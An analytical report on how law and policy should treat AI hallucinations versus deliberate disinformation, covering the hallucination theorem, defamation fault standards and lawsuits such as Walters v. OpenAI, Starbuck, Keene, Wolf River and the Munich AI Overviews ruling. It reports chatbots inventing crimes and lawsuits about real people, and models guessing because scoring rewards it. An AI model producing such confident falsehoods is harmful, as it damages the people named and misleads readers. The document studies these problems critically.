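# AI Error and Deliberate Disinformation: Should Policy Treat Them Differently?

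## How false statements are classified, and how AI systems come to make them

Generative AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and the tools that write summaries above search results, produce fluent text on almost any subject. Some of it is false, usually without anyone intending it to be. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview search summary presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. People also use generative AI to deceive. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay away from the state's Democratic primary. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025) distinguishes the two cases because only the calls were made by someone who meant to deceive.

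Much of the law on false speech depends on what the speaker knew or intended. Such law is hard to apply to the summary's claim about bees, because nobody at Google believed it or wanted anyone else to. Yet a reader who trusts the summary is as misinformed as if someone had lied.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

The best-known scheme comes from *Information Disorder*, a 2017 Council of Europe report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. The scheme classifies information by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm. Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public.

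Researchers disagree about whether "misinformation" includes lies. Some, like Wardle and Derakhshan, reserve the word for honest error, while others use it for any falsehood. For *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academic experts to choose a definition; 43% chose "false and misleading information" and 30% chose the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added. Across all the options, about 40% chose a definition that included lack of intent. The split partly followed research method, with 57% of qualitative researchers choosing such a definition, compared with 30% of quantitative researchers.

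A later panel of 42 academics and practitioners, in *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, largely accepted definitions of disinformation and misinformation based on intent, though with less enthusiasm for the definition of misinformation. The panellists also noticed that an item can change class as it spreads. A lie that a campaign plants becomes misinformation once someone who believes it passes it on.

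According to *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019), the definitions broadly agree but are hard to act on, because whoever applies them must establish both that a claim is false and what the person sharing it intended. Altay and colleagues warn that policymakers can use loose definitions to silence opponents.

The wide sense of "misinformation" is useful for AI because one can apply it to a system's false statement without first establishing anyone's motives. The narrower cases need their own names. Disinformation is falsehood from someone who knows it is false and means to deceive. Model error is a false statement that an AI system produces without any person intending it to. "Hallucination" is the common name for model errors that the system invents, though many writers also use it for errors copied from bad sources.

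### Why a language model states falsehoods

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The documents have no labels marking which statements are true. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict, which works very well for spelling and grammar.

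Language models do badly on facts that follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the task to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, which seeing more photographs of other pets would not make easier.

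The paper turns this intuition into a theorem. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and use the model to sort them: any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_IIV is the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or erroneous (IIV stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining pushes towards zero. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, classification is close to chance, so err_IIV approaches one half and the model generates errors nearly all the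 time.

For arbitrary facts, the share that appears exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the share that never appears, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Whether anyone has ever sued a particular small company is a similar kind of fact. All of this assumes error-free training text, but real text contains errors that models also copy.

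Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored works against this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A comparison of two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions shows the effect. The older model, o4-mini, ranks first on accuracy, with 24% of its answers right against 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong.

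In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. Four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of 4,326 questions twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who adopts the remedy drops in the usual rankings. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

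Whether such errors are avoidable matters for law, since it makes little sense to blame a company for carelessness about something that no care could prevent. Shao calls hallucinations structurally inevitable. OpenAI disagrees, because a model can always decline to answer. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. The theorem makes error unavoidable for a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text. A finished product doesn't have that constraint, but it becomes more reliable by answering less often, and how often it should answer is partly a commercial decision. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, is also a defendant in lawsuits over false output, and an explanation centred on industry-wide scoreboards suits its interests, though this doesn't affect the mathematics.

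It is less settled how much of the error each cause explains. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing but does not separate them by experiment. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. They gave ten fairly small open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and measured whether each model leaned towards starting an answer or a phrase such as "I don't know". The measure separated the two sorts of question well above chance, so the relevant information was present inside the models. Even so, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

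A small add-on that read these internal signals made the decision to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more accurate. If the same holds for the largest commercial systems, which is a real "if", developers have more room to prevent errors than the birthday example suggests. (Whether a model could itself intend to deceive is a separate question, and signals of this kind do not answer it.)

Many products now search the web before they answer and write from what they find. This is called retrieval, and it helps a good deal with rare facts, but it also exposes the answer to whatever is wrong with the sources. The claim about bees came in this way. Shao also lists pages planted to mislead the system and sources that contradict each other on unsettled questions. When a topic has little reliable material, which is called a data void, the system may find only poor pages. A model can also cite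 a good page and attach details to it that aren't there.

### Is model error a category of its own?

In *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), the journal version of the argument, Shao proposes treating hallucination as a distinct form of misinformation, partly because of how the errors arise. Shao compares the training data, the training process and the checks on output to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and argues that a falsehood reaches the public when the holes line up.

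In the other part, Shao arranges inaccuracies around a ring according to how much human control they involve. Control is strongest for deliberate deepfakes and for honest mistakes caused by badly written prompts. Elsewhere on the ring are falsehoods caused by well-meant guardrails, as when an image generator misrepresents the make-up of a population to avoid stereotypes. Control is weakest for hallucinations, because a person typed the question but nobody chose the falsehood. Shao argues that fact-checking and similar remedies depend on a communicator with beliefs or an agenda, and a hallucination has no such communicator to correct or persuade.

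Shao's use of the label "misinformation" is somewhat inconsistent. The definition covers anything that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, and so includes hallucinations, but Shao then concludes that hallucination is different from misinformation. This inconsistency doesn't undermine the claim about causes, but that claim is little help in forming a rule about responsibility. Developers with weak control over a single false sentence can still have strong control over how often such sentences appear, because they choose the data, the scoring and the checks.

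The claim about bees doesn't fit the ring neatly either. A person wrote it as a joke, and 77% of the experts in Altay and colleagues' survey would not count satire as misinformation. It became a false statement of fact when the summary left out that it was a joke.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade blame by state of mind, and the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines these states most clearly. A person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware of the relevant facts or practically certain of the result. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice such a risk when they should have. Strict liability ranks below all of these and requires no fault. Proof of a higher level also satisfies any lower one. Most disputes over false statements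 fall under civil law, which has its own versions of these terms (negligence there is a failure to take reasonable care) but keeps the same order.

Suppose a chatbot writes "Company X was sued for fraud", but nobody has ever sued Company X. The state of mind of at least four people or firms might matter. The developer trained the model. The operator, often the same company, runs the product in which the sentence appeared. The user typed the question and may have repeated the answer. The fourth is whoever wrote the web page, if the chatbot drew on one.

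| Rung | What someone must prove | Who would answer for "Company X was sued for fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wanted to deceive or to do harm | A rival who plants a fake court report for chatbots to find, or a user who coaxes the sentence out of one in order to spread it |
| Knowledge | The person knew the sentence was false, whatever their aim | A user who has checked the court records and posts it anyway for the clicks; an operator that has confirmed the mistake and leaves it up |
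| Recklessness | The person saw a serious risk that it was false and went ahead | An operator or developer that receives Company X's complaint and ignores it |
| Negligence | A reasonable person would have taken more care | A developer that never tested for invented accusations; an operator that skipped an affordable check; a user who republished without looking; a page author who mixed up two firms |
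| Strict liability | The sentence was false, did harm and came from the defendant | Whoever the rule names, most likely the operator or developer, even after every reasonable precaution |

False statements that a model makes up are common but hard to classify, since no one can be spreading them knowingly or recklessly until a person discovers the mistake. Notice matters so much because once Company X has told the operator about the specific falsehood, the operator can no longer say it did not know. Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), tentatively argues that a company which receives such notice and refuses to act may meet the American standard of actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he compares such a company to a reporter who hears from the subject of a story that the accusation is wrong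 and publishes the story without checking.

It is less clear whether a company is reckless just because it knows that its model sometimes invents things. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* assumes that algorithms cannot form the required intent, and suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying a model likely to produce falsehoods. Every developer knows that its models sometimes produce them, so if courts interpreted that test broadly, the whole industry would count as reckless.

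In American defamation law, the level of fault that Company X must prove depends on whether it is a public figure. Public figures have to show actual malice, as Volokh explained to Lawfare, but negligence might be enough for a private party with provable losses. In a Jotwell review of his article, that negligence lies in the program's design or operation, as with a badly designed product that injures a customer. Wolf River, a real company in a similar position to the hypothetical Company X, sued Google over AI-generated misstatements. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) reports that Wolf River could point to contracts it had lost.

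Volokh finds negligence a difficult choice of standard. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Justice Byron White on both sides: having to pay for the harm they cause may make publishers too timid, yet other businesses pay for theirs "as a cost of doing business". Defamation law has long dealt with people who repeat false accusations, but the Dallas Bar Association's *Headnotes March 2026* (2026) notes that courts have yet to decide what counts as negligence or actual malice when a user repeats something a chatbot invented.

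### Three tests for a rule

Lawmakers have written rules that depend on state of mind, the size of the service, or the nature of the claim.

The **intent test** makes responsibility depend on what someone knew or meant. Its main appeal is that people can keep talking without fear of being punished for honest mistakes. Its drawback is that when a model invents an accusation against a company and nobody knows it is false, the company can lose contracts and have no one to hold responsible.

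Under the **scale test**, duties grow with the number of people reached or the number of errors made. Germany's former Network Enforcement Act, for instance, applied to platforms with more than two million users (Meese and Tan, 2026, *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation*). A product with hundreds of millions of users can produce more falsehoods than any single liar could write, even if its error rate is tiny, and its maker can usually afford to check. But a small chatbot can ruin Company X just as thoroughly, and a user threshold would exempt the chatbot.

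The **verifiability test** confines regulation to claims that available evidence can show to be false. Meese and Tan describe something close to it in a European ruling that can require search engines to delist "manifestly inaccurate" personal data. The test spares officials from judging opinions and predictions, but lets them act on claims such as an invented lawsuit, which court records can usually disprove. However, the best evidence can change, as early findings about COVID-19 did, and the test does not cover misleading selections of true facts.

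## Walters v. OpenAI and the question of fault in American defamation law

The invented lawsuit against Company X has a real counterpart. In May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. ChatGPT replied that the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, for defrauding it and embezzling its funds. Walters was not a party to the case, and nobody had accused him of anything. He sued OpenAI in a Georgia court that June. The law firm Haynes Boone calls the outcome the first known thoroughly reasoned American decision on defamation by AI.

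### What ChatGPT wrote and what the journalist did

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the chats from logs. Riehl first pasted in sections of the real complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and gave ChatGPT only the complaint's web address. He was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not open web pages, and ChatGPT replied within a second that it couldn't. Riehl tried the same address again, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary anyway. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, this summary identified Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. When Riehl asked for news reports on the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation filed the complaint.

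Riehl was unusually hard to fool. He had the foundation's press release and the complaint, and he had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. ChatGPT had given him what he called "flat-out fictional" answers before, and a warning about inaccurate information about people appeared under the text box. Within about 90 minutes he had confirmed that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

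### Three grounds for one result

In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered their evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a reader could reasonably take a statement as describing actual facts. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not, given the warnings, the knowledge cutoff and ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link. Riehl himself had not believed the output. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes a brief in which Walters had argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and that people do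 not read research tools as fiction.

The second reason was lack of fault. To show negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and evidence that OpenAI did less, but he offered neither. In testimony that Walters did not rebut, OpenAI's expert, Jules White, said that the company had worked hard to reduce hallucination, that predicting and preventing every such error is nearly impossible, and that checking the accuracy of answers as the model writes them is not technically feasible.

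Walters argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would sometimes generate false information. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. If knowing that errors occur were enough, a developer that had spent years reducing them would be liable on the same terms as one that had done nothing. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's objection that under Walters's theory a developer could not operate such a model "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

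This defeats the argument Walters made, but it doesn't address a stronger one. Negligence requires only that reasonable care would have prevented this error, not that the company could have prevented every error. ChatGPT had just stated, correctly, that it could not read the document. A better-prepared plaintiff would have asked an expert why the system then summarised it anyway, and what it would have cost OpenAI to prevent that.

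Cason's last ground was that Walters could not recover damages. Walters had admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. The law often presumes harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He also could not claim punitive damages, because Georgia requires a plaintiff to ask for a retraction first and he had not.

### Actual malice when nobody wrote the sentence

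Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, with an audience he put at 1.2 million for each quarter-hour of his programme. He therefore also had to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, with or without ill will. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court imposed this requirement on public officials who sue over criticism, and later cases extended it to public figures. The Court feared that people who could be ruined by an honest mistake would stop criticising those in power. States cannot lower the standard because it rests on the First Amendment, which also limits laws against election falsehoods. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil cases.

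The lower standard for private people, usually negligence, goes back to *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let each state set its own standard as long as it did not impose liability without fault. That limit is one reason Cason's phrase "strict liability" mattered so much. On matters of public concern, even a private plaintiff must show actual malice to win presumed or punitive damages, as distinct from compensation for losses they can prove.

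The actual malice test assumes that somebody considered the statement before it was published. A reporter knows what the article says, so a court can ask what the reporter believed about it. With a chatbot, the first person to see the sentence is usually the user. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, and the same will be true of almost every hallucination the first time it appears. Developers therefore face almost no risk of liability under this test, and less than newspapers do, at least when a public figure sues over a new error.

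When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must also show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. It is unclear who those people are at a company where hundreds of engineers shape a model and none of them chooses its sentences.

Negligence fits somewhat better, because a court can examine how a company designed and tested its product. But courts usually compare the defendant to a reasonable publisher, and publishers check stories before printing them. A developer can only make false answers rarer, warn about them and respond to complaints. Eric Goldman, a law professor, writes on his blog that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. Smaller companies, he adds, may struggle to meet that standard.

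Another line of cases could undo the protection altogether. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) describes a ruling against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, in which the judge found that the mathematics behind a chatbot does not amount to an intent to express a message. She placed the output outside the First Amendment and treated the service as a product, subject to product liability law. Actual malice is hard to prove against developers because there is no speaker, but if defamation courts took the same view as this judge, the absence of a speaker would also remove the reason for requiring that proof.

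### How a complaint changes what a company knows

Walters did not tell OpenAI about the error before he sued. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he complained to Google for almost two years. He had sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's statement that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the two sides settled that August. In October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, which linked him to several sexual assaults, a conviction for violating a restraining order and the shooting of a man in the leg, among other things. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

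Starbuck's complaints to Google go back to December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, its chatbot at the time, was spreading falsehoods about him, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. He sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached its legal department. All 22 statements in the lawsuit date from after the second letter.

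On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and in Delaware a case can proceed if the plaintiff could possibly succeed, a lower standard than in federal court. The ruling therefore does not establish what Google did. The judge did accept that notice can supply the missing state of mind. Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods, that they reached the people who police the output, and that those people could have acted but did not.

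Each of those steps could still fail. Neither side gave the court the letters. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling whoever was responsible for the output. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fall outside that group, because there is little case law and managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort".

A harder problem is that a letter denying one invented crime does not give Google notice of the next one its tools will invent. The claim about 6 January is the strongest for Starbuck, because it appears four times in his list and he had already publicly sued Meta over it. If the letters named that claim, its later appearances look much less like innocent errors. The shooting claim looks more like a new, innocent error. Starbuck might answer that a company is reckless if it knows its tools keep inventing crimes for one particular man and still lets them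 answer questions about his criminal record. This argument is narrower than the one that failed in Walters, which rested on knowledge that the model hallucinates in general, and a company could comply with it without shutting down its product.

Starbuck also argues that the statements were intentional, alleging that a Google chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, this would be a case of disinformation. Brittain (2025) reported that Google told the court Starbuck had misused its tools to make them hallucinate. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google statement that the company works hard to keep its models unbiased.

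Adams called the theory sensational but, before any evidence was in, would not rule out that the tool could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. This is doubtful, because a chatbot produces a confession the same way it produces a criminal record, by generating plausible text, and its ordinary training does not reveal what executives privately intended. The claim that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about Starbuck is also doubtful, since that number came from the chatbot too. Google pointed out that Starbuck wants the court to accept its AI's statements about Google while rejecting those about him. Adams let both allegations stand because the rules forbade her to draw inferences in Google's favour. To prove intent, Starbuck will need documents and testimony from the people who built the system.

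James Keene's suit is a clearer example of notice. Keene is an author and, by his own description, a former FBI operative, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. His complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews said he was serving life without parole for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article for the life sentence, although the article did not say he had received one. He says he complained on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI.

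In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in northern Illinois, let part of the case proceed, treating Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from a small blog that follows AI lawsuits, reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October and that Google had not yet answered it. According to the new complaint, an Overview in June 2026 again described him as serving life without parole, more than a year after his first objection. If the alleged apology is genuine, someone at Google knew that this claim was false. Other statements he added are less useful to him, such as one calling him a former "drug-dealing kingpin", because an apology for the life-sentence claim doesn't show that Google knew this one was false too.

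### Wolf River Electric and the private plaintiff

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, may not have to prove what anyone at Google knew. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh considers its case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company is apparently not a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses.

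Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), with the complaint attached, describes how employees found an AI Overview in September 2024 falsely stating that the Minnesota attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The overview cited four pages. One was the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit, which lists ten parties connected with solar sales, none of them Wolf River. Another was a news story on the same suit that never mentions the company. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name, which led them to further versions of the claim.

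PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in March 2025 the claim led one customer to cancel a $150,000 contract, another to cancel one worth $39,680, and a non-profit organisation to withdraw from projects worth about $174,000. The first customer cancelled even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured them that the claim was false. In a letter served with the complaint, Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, a much larger sum that it would have to link to the Overviews. Google said that it "acted quickly to fix it", but on 11 November 2025 a search for complaints about Wolf River still returned the claim that the attorney general was suing.

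No court has yet ruled on negligence in the case. In the latest reported ruling, on 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

A verdict may never come. Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle the cases in which they are vulnerable. Meta settled Starbuck's suit. An earlier suit, by a man whom Microsoft's Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist, went to private arbitration. If strong claims are settled or arbitrated, judges will make the law mostly from weak ones, including the extremely weak claim in Walters.

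### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

American websites rarely have to defend themselves against libel suits over what their users write. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, the provider of an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. This protection applies even after the company learns that a post is false. In March 2026, a federal judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss defamation claims against Google over other people's posts in *Raymond E. Teague, Jr. v. Google* (Kornmann, 2026).

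Section 230 does not protect anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information at issue. It therefore seems not to cover an accusation that a chatbot composes from scratch, because no outsider wrote the sentence. Court filings suggest that OpenAI and Google recognize this problem. OpenAI's summary judgment brief does not cite Section 230 among its authorities, and Google did not include it in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case. Google assumed, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

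The question remains unsettled as of December 2026. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses *Bouck*, in which a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling also came at the pleading stage and binds no other court. Google would have a better argument for immunity if its search summary had accurately repeated a false statement from someone else's page, but Wolf River alleges that none of the cited pages contained the claim.

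### Would disclaimers excuse any falsehood?

The best argument for the Walters result is Cason's practical point that nobody could offer a general-purpose chatbot if every false sentence brought liability, however careful the developer. A Munich court has nonetheless held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, a ruling Google said it would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026). *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that the Walters result also creates good incentives. Companies that can defend themselves by showing care will, on this view, spend money on reducing errors and be open about the ones that remain, and journalists will learn to check chatbot output because they could be liable for repeating it.

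The less evidence of care courts demand, the weaker the incentive to reduce errors. Disclaimers could weaken that incentive because they helped OpenAI twice, first as a reason nobody could take the output as fact and then as proof of reasonable care. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this kind of lawsuit is over. Any company can print a warning at almost no cost, and a general warning doesn't tell readers which sentence is false. Few people would let a newspaper falsely accuse a man of embezzlement because a notice on every page admitted that some stories were wrong.

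OpenAI has gone further in places, suggesting that "probabilistic" output can never really count as fact. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* criticises this suggestion. The criticism seems right, since "the attorney general is suing Wolf River" tells a customer the same thing however the software chose the words.

Cason's opinion can be read more narrowly. She tied her conclusion to a reader "like Riehl", who had the real complaint in front of him and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Wolf River's customers had neither advantage. PPC Land reports that the notice on some of the Overviews appeared only after users clicked "Show more", and that it called generative AI "experimental" without mentioning that the text might be false. Judges in the newer cases have also been cautious about disclaimers. Adams declined to consider Google's without evidence of who had seen them, and noted that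 Delaware, unlike Georgia in Cason's reading, does not require the reader to have believed the statement. In Keene's case, the court treated whether a disclaimer was present as a disputed fact. A commentary on Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that warnings may count for less as people come to trust AI more, which developers are working hard to achieve.

One can therefore accept Cason's point about strict liability and still reject a general defence based on disclaimers. Developers would not be liable for every fabricated statement, but they would have to show that they took reasonable care and acted on complaints.

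Even then, the outcome would depend heavily on who the plaintiff is. A verifiability test would treat the main claims in all four suits alike, because court records can show that nobody sued Walters or Wolf River and that Keene is not serving a life sentence. A scale test would separate Walters, whose accusation reached one reader, from the plaintiffs named in search summaries that anyone might see. American defamation law considers reach mainly in setting damages. Starbuck and Keene must prove a higher degree of fault than Wolf River because they are better known, although the software that produced the falsehoods did not handle any of the three more carefully.

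## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Two Munich publishers had much the same complaint as Wolf River Electric: Google's AI Overviews had confused them with companies accused of wrongdoing. They won a court order less than four months after first complaining, without having to show what anyone at Google knew or how careful the company had been. German law allowed this because they asked the court to stop the claims, not for money.

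### Three searches and a complaint form

One claimant is a publishing house with 12 brands and an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which mostly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the judgment of the Landgericht München I, a regional court (LG München I, 2026), a search on 20 January 2026 combined the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as "known for dubious business practices". It listed subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and included a warning to be extremely careful. A search on 26 January returned a different text, with a new claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

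Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and didn't mention the publishers. The publishers supplied an affidavit stating that they had no connection with the companies the Overviews had linked them to, and Google offered no real evidence against it.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

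Google argued that the improvement had ended the matter. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims came back, and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate them again. This seems right for a language model, since two searches six days apart had already produced two different sets of accusations. A search that produces no accusations is therefore weak evidence that later searches won't.

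### Why the judges treated the Overview as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another's rights and someone who only contributes to the interference. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had long treated search engines as contributors, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Google argued that it was still only a contributor, and that the publishers' complaint revealed no obvious violation because Google had no way of knowing whether the companies were connected.

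The judges first considered the wording of the Overview, which answered the query with a "Yes", sorted its accusations under headings that none of the linked pages used, and added advice on what to do. They attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. They considered this control sufficient even though nobody at Google had chosen the sentences.

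The court gave most weight to the fact that none of the sources contained the central claims. The linked pages included nothing connecting the publishers with the other companies and no accusation that the publishers constantly changed names.

Google relied on a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had refused to make search engines check pages in advance. That court reasoned that people cannot sensibly use the internet without search, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to an Overview. In their view, links already make the amount of data manageable, so the summary is convenient but not indispensable, and Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. An earlier decision on autocomplete did not help Google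 either, because the Overview had answered a question rather than just suggesting one.

The point about comparing an Overview with its sources could matter in other countries too. OpenAI's expert in Walters ruled out live accuracy checks, but ChatGPT had no document to check against in that case. An Overview comes with its sources attached, and checking whether a page mentions a company is much easier than checking whether an accusation is true. The judges cited no technical evidence on how well such a check would work at Google's scale, but Google gave them none for its claim that liability would make AI in search impossible.

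Some of the accusations may have come from real customer reviews, but the judges held that Google had adopted these too, because the Overview had reworded them. By that reasoning, even a faithful paraphrase of someone else's false page might count as Google's own statement. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, questions whether putting information into natural language should be enough to count as adopting it, given that search engines have always processed and arranged other people's content automatically. This objection is good for paraphrases but weak for an accusation that no source contains.

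### The hosting exemption and the gap in protection

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, if it acts quickly once it does know. This hosting exemption is narrower than Section 230, which has no such condition. The Munich judges refused to apply the exemption because Google had composed the text rather than just hosting someone else's.

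They also noted that the exemption lets national courts order a host to stop an infringement. Google might therefore have lost this case even if it had counted as a host. The exemption would matter more if the publishers sued for damages.

The judges then considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the cited pages, because those writers had never made the accusations. If showing that a claim was unlawful took some investigation, Google would not have to act either, and the publishers would have no one to sue.

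This is a strong argument against the "obvious violations" limit, but a weaker one for making Google liable from the moment the text appears. A duty to investigate every reasonable complaint would close most of the gap, leaving only the days before the complaint arrives. The judges considered such a rule but left the question open because the result would have been the same. The publishers had complained twice, and Google still hadn't compared the Overview with its sources. Grünecker suggests that this part of the judgment may be more important for search companies than the question of whose statement the Overview was.

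### Hurried readers and the argument from disclaimers

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The judges replied by citing the "front-page reader" of German press law, who glances at a headline but doesn't turn to the article inside. If a headline makes a complete statement of its own, the publisher is responsible for it, even if the article corrects it. The Overview also made a complete statement of its own, and its text didn't warn that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

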